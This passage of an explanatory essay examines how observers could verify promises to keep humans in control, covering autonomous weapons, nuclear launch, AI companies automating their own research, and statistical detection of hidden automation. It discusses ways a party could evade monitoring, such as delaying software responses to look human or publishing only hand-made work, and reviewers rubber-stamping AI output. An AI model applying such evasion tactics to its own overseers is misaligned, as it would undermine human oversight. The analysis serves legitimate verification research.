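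None of the signs settled the question. Nobody published reaction times or a count of operators. The Observer reports that someone later recovered the remains of a Kargu-2, but those remains would look the same after an autonomous or a manual attack, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. Kallenborn told The Verge that a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually", though he thought the panel had heavily implied autonomous use. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London, accepted that the drone could be used that way but said that we don't necessarily know if it was. He also pointed out that howitzers and long-range missiles were used in the same fighting, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

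### Claims from Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has left much more wreckage, but claims about autonomy there are similarly hard to verify. Russia's KYB-BLA, which waits over an area before diving at a target, can also operate with or without a person in control. Peace News' *It's time to stop the drift towards 'Killer Robots'* found no evidence of which mode Russian forces had used, and judged the maker's claims about the weapon's abilities almost certainly exaggerated.

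The British Brimstone missile is a more useful case because its method is not in dispute. In The Telegraph's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots*, Justin Bronk of RUSI calls it the nearest thing to a fully autonomous weapon seen in the war up to that point. Its operators assign an area, and the missile can find and destroy tanks or other vehicles inside it. A person chooses the area and the type of target, and software chooses the particular vehicle. Even with a complete record of an attack, the parties could not establish whether a person chose the target until they agreed on what counts as choosing a target.

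By November 2026, activists were saying that armed forces had used drones capable of independent strikes in a few conflicts, but not widely (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

### Sealed records of each attack

If wreckage and behaviour cannot show whether a person chose the target, a treaty could require the attacker to keep proof. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed a way to do this without revealing military secrets. Their treaty would require a person in the loop, deciding on every attack by a remotely operated weapon. A person on the loop, who supervises the weapon and can intervene, would be enough only for a narrow class of defensive systems.

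The scheme relies on a *hash*, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing any part of the file changes the code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. It would work like this:

1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. The state keeps this record.
2. A device at the console stores a hash of the record and the time of the command. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its design would be public.
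3. A second glass box on the weapon stores the time of firing and a hash of the weapon's own data. The console sends its code to the weapon straight after the attack, to show that the two were in contact.
4. Inspectors from an international body collect the codes on regular visits. If they later ask about an attack, the state hands over the record, and they check that it still produces the same hash.

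The inspectors would also compare the times, as in these three invented attacks.

| Command at the console | Weapon fires | What the inspectors can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 14:03:07 | 14:03:09 | The command could have caused the attack |
| 14:20:31 | 14:20:30 | The weapon fired before the command |
| None | 15:02:44 | No registered console ordered the attack |

A matching hash proves that nobody has altered the record since the console sealed it, but not that the operator made a real decision. An operator who approved every target the software suggested, after a second's glance, would still produce codes that all matched. The record itself would reveal more, because it would show how long each target was on the screen before the command. Gubrud and Altmann also want the commander to have enough information to judge the target without relying on the machine's assessment. That standard is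 much stricter than a signature, though inspectors would still have to decide how many seconds of looking are enough, as the judge did in Bock's case.

Under the 2013 proposal, inspectors would ask for records when they had enough evidence to suspect a violation. Altmann's 2024 version adds random checks, which are effective if the records are complete. If 1% of a state's attacks broke the rule and inspectors examined 300 at random, they would have about a 95% chance of selecting at least one violation. The state would hand over the records some months after the attack, when they were no longer useful to an enemy.

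Altmann would also let outside signs, such as reaction speed and the number of independent groups, justify a request for the file. This is a better use of these signs than a direct accusation, because a wrongly suspected state can clear itself by producing the file.

The scheme is weakest for weapons that destroy themselves when they attack, as the Kargu-2 does, because no glass box would survive for inspectors to read. Altmann would have the drone send its data to the control station before impact, and the station would then compute and store both hashes. But this removes the independent check, because the side under suspicion holds both halves of the evidence. The data may also be incomplete if an enemy jams the link in the final seconds.

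A state could also keep some weapons off the register. Gubrud and Altmann argued that powerful autonomous weapons would need development and testing on a scale that is hard to hide. This argument is more persuasive for a system meant to destroy warships than for a cheap quadcopter with new software. Outside observers would have to notice an attack that matched none of the codes, then work out who was responsible. Altmann accepts that possible ways to cheat still need systematic study, and that the devices need testing.

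His scheme and Kallenborn's suit different situations. Sealed records give much better evidence, but only about a state that has agreed to keep them, whereas investigators can collect a crashed drone from an enemy that has made no such agreement.

### Whether such a rule can be defined

Some doubt that anyone can observe compliance. Altmann quotes a US national commission on AI, which judged arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable" but also recommended work on ways to verify it. JAPCC's *Arms Control of Unmanned Weapons Systems* argues that traditional verification faces "almost insurmountable obstacles", because the military character of some unmanned systems may become clear only when someone uses them. This is a serious objection to counting weapons in advance, but much less of a problem for Altmann and Kallenborn, who start from an attack that has already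 happened.

Other sceptics reject the category itself. Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, argue that designers can add autonomous functions to almost any weapon, so a treaty cannot meaningfully regulate autonomous weapons as a class. Most definitions also cover weapons that are already legal. Far more people worry about software that picks out individuals by their faces than about navigation software. A ban on autonomous weapons could also fail to cover a program that recommends targets to people, even if its use greatly increased civilian deaths.

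Conn and colleagues propose listing the autonomous functions of each system and the risks of each function. A public database would cover functions in general, and a more detailed one would cover each weapon, though its developers would probably keep that one secret. These databases would help a state control its own weapons but would do little for a rival, who could look up what facial recognition does in the public one without learning whether a particular drone used it.

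The objection about definitions is also weaker against a rule about attacks than against a rule about weapons. The rule "A person must select each target" applies to a Kargu-2 in either mode, whether or not it counts as an autonomous weapon. But the rule would still have to define "select". Gubrud and Altmann found that the US military's policy relied on the operator's selection of targets without explaining what that involved. They asked whether an operator must place a cursor over the target, or can just say "Go" when the system offers only one.

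### The UN talks after November 2026

Governments have made some progress on defining autonomous weapons, which they discuss under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the convention's expert group, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The group had agreed to this description only provisionally.

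The word "can" makes the definition depend on what a weapon is able to do, so a Kargu-2 would probably meet it even when a person chose every target. A ban on everything that fits the definition would be easier to verify from wreckage, because investigators would need to show only that the drone had an autonomous mode. It would also prohibit many drones that armed forces now fly by remote control and are unlikely to give up.

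The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. The convention's review conference in Geneva had to decide what to do next. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on rules. During the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots gave its count of supporters in a statement titled *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus, so any country can block a decision.

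According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), published by a group that campaigns for such rules, at about two in the morning on the last night the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention had been removed.

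The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to continue the talks for two more years. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that countries may suggest binding or optional rules. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a significant achievement, while campaigners called it a delay. The states in the talks have so far not agreed to keep a person in the loop, so a rival has no promise under the convention to verify.

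### Nuclear launch: a promise with no decisions to observe

In 2022, the United States, Britain and France jointly committed to maintaining human control over nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement included no way to check whether either country was doing so.

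Outside observers have almost no behaviour from which to infer whether a nuclear arsenal is automated. Armies launch drones in huge numbers, but the only nuclear attacks in war took place on two days in August 1945. Observers see no launches year after year, whether an arsenal is automated or under human control.

The silence is very weak evidence of human control, because an automated system might have reacted to a false alarm. Suppose that an automated arsenal would have a 2% chance each year of launching by mistake, while people would always recognise the error. The automated arsenal would then have a 0.98²⁰, or 67%, chance of staying silent for 20 years. Two quiet decades would therefore multiply the odds of human control by only 1 / 0.67, or about 1.5. If the automated system were more reliable, this factor would be even closer to 1.

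People make decisions in the steps before a launch, but a rival seldom sees those decisions. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. The outside world did not learn of this until the 1990s. An American observer would have seen nothing whether a person or a program had rejected the alarm.

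The 2024 statement also covers only the decision to use the weapons. Software could still interpret the warning, estimate the size of the attack and recommend a response, leaving a president a few minutes to agree. That would keep the promise as worded, although the president's approval might be little more than nominal. Military exercises could give a rival clues about which steps are automated, but a state chooses which procedure to rehearse and could use a different one in a crisis.

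## AI developers: estimating how much of the research is automated

Before releasing a model, an AI company makes thousands of research decisions, such as which ideas to test, which experiments to run and which results to trust. Outsiders see only the finished model, some code and papers, and whatever the company discloses about its methods.

A rival or a government may want to know how many of those decisions software now makes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 2024 consensus statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which holds that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Like the lenders, a company that promised this would have a reason to break its word, because unsupervised AI research could put it ahead of competitors that kept theirs.

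### The pace of progress at one company

If AI does much of a company's research, its models may improve faster. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that AI had raised the pace of progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical level. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took two numbers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the causes multiply, AI's part of a doubling is

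2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

and everything else contributes 2^0.2, or about 1.15.

METR's staff, who had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, relied partly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, perhaps because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

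An outsider could have collected only the first of these inputs:

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Scores of released models | Anyone can test them |
| Scores of unreleased models | Anthropic |
| Training compute, headcount and use of AI | Anthropic |
| Staff opinions | Anthropic's surveys and about 15 METR interviews |
| AI's 80% share of the acceleration | METR's judgement |

Anthropic could remove confidential information before publication, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the redactions included METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. A rival therefore can't check the 80% figure. Lifland and colleagues also extrapolated from staff members'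 estimates of their own speed-up and from Anthropic's published chart of how much of its research AI does, so their forecasts depended on the company too.

The released models alone were less conclusive. Mowshowitz (2026) accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they fitted a single jump, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, and no other change in pace. The scores of unreleased models ruled out that explanation. Todd had warned in the spring, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that Mythos was one data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute.

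Outside forecasters had not expected this result. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance that progress would be at least 1.7 times as fast by November. Either these forecasters missed a large change at a company they were watching closely, or METR's estimate is too high.

### Other ways to double the pace

A break test like the one for filling stations could date a change in pace, but it could not explain the change. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt:

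software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Labour includes work by people and by AI, and R&D compute is the computing power that runs their experiments. The table shows four ways to double the pace under this model. Each multiple is relative to what the company would otherwise have had.

| What changed | Labour | R&D compute | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up the researchers | × 3.5 | × 1 | × 2 |
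| AI speeds up the researchers, and the company buys compute to match | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| The company hires more people and buys compute, without AI | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| The company only buys compute | × 1 | × 4.7 | × 2 |

Someone who sees only the finished models cannot tell these four companies apart. Job advertisements and new data centres could help, but a company's spending on chips does not reveal how it divides the chips among experiments, training and serving customers.

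Tadepalli thinks Anthropic is closest to the second row, because a company whose researchers speed up has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. That would put AI's share of the acceleration below half. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli's objection concerns compute for experiments. If people with access to internal data leave AI's share open to dispute, a rival without that data has little chance of determining it.

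Releasing finished work sooner can also look like faster research. Suppose a company finishes a model every six months and normally tests each one for six months before release. Models finished in January and July come out in July and the following January. If the company tests the next model, finished that same January, for only one month, it comes out in February. The gap between releases has shrunk from six months to one, although the researchers have worked at the same speed. The effect is temporary, so an observer can rule it out by watching for long enough. A company that keeps its best models to itself makes its research look slower than it is.

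Even when the cause of a faster pace is known, it is hard to convert that pace into a labour speed-up. Cotra notes that progress comes from training compute as well as better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, the labour speed-up has to be the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough estimate of the labour speed-up required at present is ten times, compared with 3.5 in the table.

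The speed-up does put a lower limit on the share of working hours that has been automated. If researchers finish the same work *S* times as fast and do their own part of it no faster than before, AI has taken over tasks that used to fill at least 1 − 1/*S* of their time. A speed-up of 3.5 implies at least 71%, and a speed-up of ten at least 90%. But an agreement to keep people involved would concern decisions, not hours. Writing and debugging code can take weeks, while choosing which experiment to run may take an afternoon, so a company could automate 90% of the hours and still have a person make every such choice.

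### Estimating the machine-written share of a collection

Published code and text give an observer more to examine than a few model releases do. An observer often can't tell whether a person or a language model wrote a particular paragraph, but can estimate the machine-written share of a large collection without classifying any single item.

The method treats the collection as a mixture. This invented example sorts 1,000 press releases by how many "marker" words they contain, which are words that language models use more often than people do.

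| Marker words | Texts by people | Texts by a model | The collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 50% | 815 |
| One | 8% | 30% | 130 |
| Two or more | 2% | 20% | 55 |

Let α be the machine-written share. If pₖ is the share of human texts in row *k* and qₖ the share of machine texts, the mixture should put this share of the collection in that row:

mₖ = (1 − α) pₖ + α qₖ

The observer then looks for the α that makes the actual counts nₖ most probable, which is the one with the highest *log-likelihood*:

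L(α) = Σ nₖ log mₖ

| α | Expected: none | Expected: one | Expected: two or more | L(α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 860 | 102 | 38 | −599.5 |
| 21% | 816 | 126 | 58 | −591.6 |
| 30% | 780 | 146 | 74 | −595.8 |

The best fit is 21%. With 1,000 texts, the standard error is about three percentage points, and with 100,000 it would be about 0.3. Accusations about individual texts would be much less reliable, because people would have written about 27% of even those texts with two or more marker words.

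The observer needs labelled data to fill in the first two columns. Labelled text is unusually easy to get, because people wrote nearly everything published before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and a researcher can ask a language model to write similar documents. The thesis *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) tested the method on human and machine press releases mixed in known proportions. Its estimates for corporate press releases followed the same pattern over time whichever GPT model supplied the machine examples.

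*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to documents from January 2022 to September 2024.

| Documents | Number | Share of text that models wrote or modified, late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer complaints about financial firms | 687,241 | About 18% |
| Corporate press releases | 537,413 | Up to 24% |
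| Job postings | 304.3 million | Just under 10% in small firms |
| United Nations press releases | 15,919 | Nearly 14% |

Growth had levelled off by 2024. Liang and colleagues suggest that either people had stopped adopting the tools or newer models had become harder to recognise, and the estimates alone cannot show which. The figures are also two years old.

A larger collection reduces random error but does not correct a wrong reference column. Suppose that people have picked up some of the models' vocabulary, so human texts now divide into 85%, 11% and 4% instead of 90%, 8% and 2%. The same 1,000 press releases then give an α of about 10%, less than half the earlier estimate. An AI company's unreleased model creates a similar problem, because outsiders cannot generate samples from it.

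*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti et al., 2025) estimates that AI wrote 30.1% of the Python functions from American developers by December 2024. Daniotti and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions and ran it on more than 80 million code contributions by 200,000 developers on GitHub.

A classifier judges items one by one, but an observer can correct the total if its error rates are known. If *f* is the share that it flags, *t* the share of AI-written functions it catches and *e* its false positive rate, then

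α = (f − e) / (t − e)

If the classifier flags 30% of functions as AI-written (*f*), detects 90% of the functions that AI wrote (*t*), and wrongly flags 5% of those that humans wrote (*e*), the corrected share is 29%. If it detected only 60% of the AI-written functions because newer models write differently, and still flagged 30% overall, the corrected share would be 45%.

### What AI companies publish

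Unlike those two studies, Bodkin and colleagues looked at AI companies in particular. They searched for visible traces of AI tools in *pull requests* (proposed changes to a program) across 2,135 public code collections from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. They found no traces in early 2024, but found them in 17% of pull requests by the second quarter of 2026.

They call the 17% a floor, because a programmer can use AI without leaving a trace. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. The two figures measure different things in different organisations, so the gap between them is not a measure of the method's error. But a rival who relied only on the visible traces would probably have badly underestimated how much the leading companies use AI.

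AI companies publish very little of their work, which is a larger problem that better detection would not solve. Their training code, failed experiments and internal discussions stay private. The work they publish may also be unrepresentative, since a tool for outside programmers needs more careful human attention than a script that someone runs once. A company that wanted to look less automated could publish only the work its staff had done by hand.

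### More code without as much more software

Outsiders can count code contributions more easily than decisions, but contributions may be a poor proxy for decisions. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. AI came to write about 90% of pull requests, and their total number grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its early-2025 level, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

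Measured by authorship, this firm was about 90% automated, but at least one person still reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Some of the human reviews may have been nominal, since approvals without any comment roughly doubled. An observer could not infer any of this from the growth in pull requests.

Writing more code also doesn't necessarily produce more finished software. Suppose a firm's programmers use AI to write three times as much code, but the firm releases only a third more software. An observer who counted code would infer a much larger change at the firm than one who counted releases. Neither count measures automation. The amount of code rises even when AI writes code that nobody needs, and releases can stay flat because people still have to test the software, approve it and decide what to ship.

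The same difficulty affects the best-known number from inside an AI company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), whose METR colleagues do not all agree with the analysis, tried to work out the gain from the code. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time coding, and AI has not helped with anything else, a standard economic model gives

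speed-up = (increase in code)^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

for a β of one half. Part of the increase may be padding. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for a task. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, the real increase is 4.4 times and the formula gives 2.1. Kwa also mentions code that works but is barely useful, such as a web page that displays the dependencies between a project's tasks. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5.

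Staff surveys can also overstate AI's contribution if they measure only speed. METR (2026) separated speed from value in a survey of AI use, because people with AI do extra tasks that would not otherwise have been worth their time. They finish those tasks much faster than they could by hand, which raises the measured speed-up more than the value of their work.

### The company's own account

Companies have disclosed more about automation than outsiders could have inferred. Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged but still had large gaps in its judgement about which goals to pursue. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic was reporting by August that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development.

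That word covers an arrangement that an agreement might allow, in which Claude does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. The definition does not require the person to understand what they approve. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also found that, in the public code they studied, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to less than half the early-2024 rate. Reviewers may have become careless, but the rate would have fallen by a similar amount if they had written as many comments as before, because regular contributors were submitting nearly three times as much code.

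Developers can easily publish staff estimates of how much AI raises their output, but these estimates are hard to trust. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 research employees how much they produced with Mythos compared with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. In a review of one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. People also misjudge their own speed. Kwa recalls a METR study in which programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually made them about 20% slower.

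A company's public estimate may also leave out doubts that it expresses privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR had read, put the central estimate just below two but added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

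The doubt mattered because Anthropic's safety policy had set a formal threshold at a doubling of the pace caused by AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in its November filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks it had already met it. A government could demand the redacted evidence, and Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena it, but a competitor has only the published version.

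## How well outside observation could monitor an agreement to keep humans involved

Of the eight cases, chess gives observers the most evidence, yet officials still miss players who take only one or two moves a game from an engine. The table compares the evidence observers had in each case.

| Case | Trace | Access needed | Labelled data | Identifies one actor | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
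| Stock exchanges | Response times, linked messages | Paid public feed | Yes, from a few exchanges | No | Slower software |
| Filling stations | Sudden changes in pricing habits | Public price reports | No | Yes | Automation before records began, new managers, new laws |
| Websites | Typing, mouse movements, gaps between requests | The website's own records | Yes, from experiments | Yes, one visitor at a time | Unfamiliar software |
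| Chess | Agreement with an engine | Public moves | Partly, from old games | Yes | Rare, well-timed help |
| Debt-collection lawsuits | Suits signed per lawyer | Public court files | A few cases, through the courts | Yes | Spreading the signatures |
| EU moderation | Declarations compared with dates and volume | Compulsory public database | No | Yes | Vague labels, missing records |
| Autonomous weapons | Speed, numbers, wreckage | Sensors near the attack, captured drones | No | Not always | One drone with two modes |
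| AI developers | Pace of releases, published code and text | Public models and files | For text and code, not for research decisions | Yes | Extra computing power, unpublished work |

Every trace in the table is better evidence of automation than of human involvement, so a lender that keeps to the agreement can't prove that it is complying through its behaviour alone.

The cases differ most in whether anyone could measure the errors. Researchers studying websites made their own labelled data by running the agents themselves, although Wang and colleagues warn that future agents may behave more like people. Nobody could make such data for a filling station or a foreign army. Labels were generally hardest to get when the observer, like the lender, was watching a named rival that used private software.

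### Comparing the work with the people

A count of decisions needs no labels. Suppose that a rival's reviewers have time for *C* reviews a day at the minimum length the agreement requires, and that the rival makes *V* decisions. At most *C* of them can have had a full review, so the share that lacked one is at least

1 − *C* / *V*

If 50 reviewers each work eight hours and each decision requires one minute of review, *C* is 50 × 480 = 24,000. If *V* is 60,000, at least 60% of the decisions received less than one minute of review.

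The estimate of *C* is the weak point. With 100 reviewers, the minimum falls to 20%, and with 125 it falls to zero. An observer who wants an accusation to hold up should use the highest plausible number of reviewers. Missing some of the rival's decisions is less harmful, because a lower *V* makes the result more favourable to the rival.

The reviewers may not be employees. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a 2026 paper on human oversight, points out that developers design agents to ask their users for approval, which makes the users overseers too. An observer who counted only the company's staff would then underestimate *C* and could wrongly accuse the company of breaking the agreement.

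The calculation also doesn't rule out that reviewers approved the other 24,000 decisions without reading them too, since a nominal review takes only a click.

The number of approvals people must give depends on what counts as one decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that approving every decision "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says people cannot approve each action as agents take on longer tasks, and recommends methods including set checkpoints and batch reviews. If one approval can cover 50 actions, 60,000 actions need only 1,200 approvals, and 50 reviewers could spend 20 minutes on each. The lenders could keep the count useful by limiting how many refusals one approval may cover.

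### How many decisions an observer must watch

A rival that automates only part of its work can easily stay within its reviewers' capacity. An observer then has to look for a change in the pattern of its decisions, and needs a sample of about

*n* ≈ ln(1/α) / *D*

Here α is the false-alarm probability that the observer will tolerate, and *D* is the statistical distance between the rival's observed behaviour and human behaviour. If mᵢ is the share of the rival's decisions in category *i*, and hᵢ is the share that people alone would produce, then

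*D* = Σ mᵢ ln(mᵢ / hᵢ)

Suppose a short credit history appears as a reason in 10% of the refusals made by loan officers and 55% of those made by the rival's software. If the software secretly makes a tenth of the refusals, the overall share rises to 14.5%, and *D* is 0.145 ln(0.145 / 0.10) + 0.855 ln(0.855 / 0.90) ≈ 0.01. The table shows the sample needed when α is one in a million, for a rival that publishes 50 refusals a day.

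| Software's share | Refusals that cite a short history | *D* | Refusals needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.5% | 0.0100 | 1,400 | 4 weeks |
| 5% | 12.25% | 0.0026 | 5,200 | 15 weeks |
| 1% | 10.45% | 0.00011 | 124,000 | Almost 7 years |

For a small hidden share *q*, *D* is roughly proportional to *q*², so halving the share roughly quadruples the sample needed. This is because halving *q* halves the surplus of suspicious refusals, while random variation in the average shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. If *D* fell from 0.01 to exactly a quarter of that, 0.0025, the sample needed would be about 5,500 decisions.

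The false-alarm probability the observer tolerates matters much less. An observer who accepted one false alarm in a thousand, instead of one in a million, would need half as many decisions. The formula doesn't guarantee that the observer will detect cheating. With 1,400 refusals, the best test would miss the rival in the first row about three times in ten.

A wrong assumption about how the rival's own officers behave is a more serious problem, and a larger sample does not correct it. If an honest rival has younger customers, its officers might cite a short credit history in 14.5% of refusals without using software, the same share as in the first row.

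The lenders could reduce this risk before the agreement began by letting each other supervise a month of purely human decisions. The results would go out of date as each lender's customers changed, so the lenders would have to repeat the exercise. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recommends similar preparation for agreements between states on AI training. Government agencies, laboratories and independent scientists would test what monitoring systems can detect, and what information they leak, before negotiators become attached to a position.

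Gubrud and Altmann are more optimistic about small violations. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, they argue that national intelligence should reveal any prohibited activity large enough to be a serious strategic threat. This is plausible if the threat grows with the number of weapons, but less so for automated decisions, because machine help with a few selected decisions can matter far more than their share of the total suggests, as it can in chess.

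### What a cheat gives up by hiding

A lender that delays its software's answers to make them look human gives up the benefit of speed but keeps the savings in wages. If faster answers are worth £1 per application and the software saves £9 in wages, the delay costs the lender only a tenth of its gain. A high-frequency trader, whose profits depend on its orders arriving first, would lose nearly all of its gain from the same delay.

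Altmann thinks that faster reactions are probably the strongest military motive for autonomous weapons, so an army that slowed its weapons' reactions to match a human operator's would lose much of the benefit it wanted. It would still keep some advantages, such as a drone's ability to continue attacking after the enemy jams its radio link.

Hiding is more expensive if the observer also compares the volume of decisions with the number of staff, because the cheating lender then has to keep paying enough loan officers to handle that volume.

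| Gain from automating | What remains with human-like delays | What remains with delays and a full staff |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Nothing | Nothing |
| Savings in wages | All of it | Little, unless the staff do other work |
| Better decisions | All of it | All of it |

The two checks can therefore deter cheating even though they do not detect it. They work best against a lender that wants to cut costs. They do not deter a lender that keeps all its officers but uses software because the software judges risk better than the officers do.

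### What false alarms do to cooperation

A lender has to respond to an alarm, because a rival that faces no consequences can cheat freely. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analysed this problem for a cartel, a group of firms that agree to produce less so that prices stay high. Each firm would profit by producing more than its agreed share. The firms can't see each other's output, only the market price, which falls if one of them cheats but also if customers buy less.

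The firms in the model agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all go back to competing for a fixed number of weeks and then resume cooperating. A firm has no reason to cheat if the extra profit from cheating is no larger than the added risk of a price war multiplied by the profit it would lose in the war.

When the agreement works, no firm ever cheats, but price wars still break out whenever demand is low enough. Every firm knows that low demand caused the price war, but they have to fight it anyway, because cheating would be profitable if low prices didn't trigger price wars.

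If *F* is the chance of a false alarm in each week of cooperation, and each price war lasts *N* weeks, the share of time that the firms spend cooperating is

1 / (1 + *N* × *F*)

In Green and Porter's example, *F* is 2.5% and *N* is 10. The firms have about one price war a year and spend a fifth of their time in price wars, even though nobody has cheated. Porter estimated similar figures for American rail freight in the 1880s.

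The lenders could suspend their agreement temporarily instead of starting a price war. Suppose that cheating for a week raises the chance of an alarm from 2.5% to 12.5%, and that a ten-week suspension is just long enough to deter it. With a weaker test, cheating might raise the chance only to 7.5%. Doubling the suspension to twenty weeks would not be enough to compensate, because longer suspensions make the agreement less valuable, so each lender has less to lose by cheating. Ignoring interest, the suspension would have to last about 27 weeks, and the agreement would be in force only 60% of the time.

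Green and Porter's firms all see the same price, which is an important advantage. Two lenders that ran separate private tests could disagree about whether there had been an alarm, and one might treat the other's suspension as a breach. They would do better to agree on the data, the test and the threshold in advance, so that both always get the same result.

The lenders might also do better with a less strict agreement, for example one that lets software refuse very small loans. Each lender would then have less to gain by cheating, so a shorter suspension would be enough to deter it. Green and Porter mention that a cartel can similarly earn more overall by giving up some profit in normal times, because price wars then become rarer or shorter.

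### Inspections and secrets

An alarm could lead to an inspection instead of a suspension, which would let an honest lender clear itself. But to show that its officers really make the decisions, the lender might have to reveal how they judge risk, which is information its rival would value.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this conflict the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but so little that the other side would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned. If any monitoring thorough enough to deter cheating would reveal too much to be safe, no agreement is possible. States can avoid the conflict only when they can monitor each other well enough from outside.

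Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in several negotiations:

| Weapons | Could rivals check from outside? | Would inspections expose secrets? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships between the world wars | Yes, construction took years and was hard to hide | Nobody needed inspections | Treaties |
| Aircraft and armies between the world wars | No, a state could quickly convert civilian planes and call up conscripts | Yes, Britain feared revealing how low its stocks were | No treaty |
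| Long-range nuclear missiles | Only once satellites had improved | Nobody needed inspections | Failure in 1964, then the SALT I agreement |
| Medium-range nuclear missiles in the 1980s | No, the launchers were mobile | Yes, until negotiators narrowed the inspections | The INF Treaty, at the second attempt |

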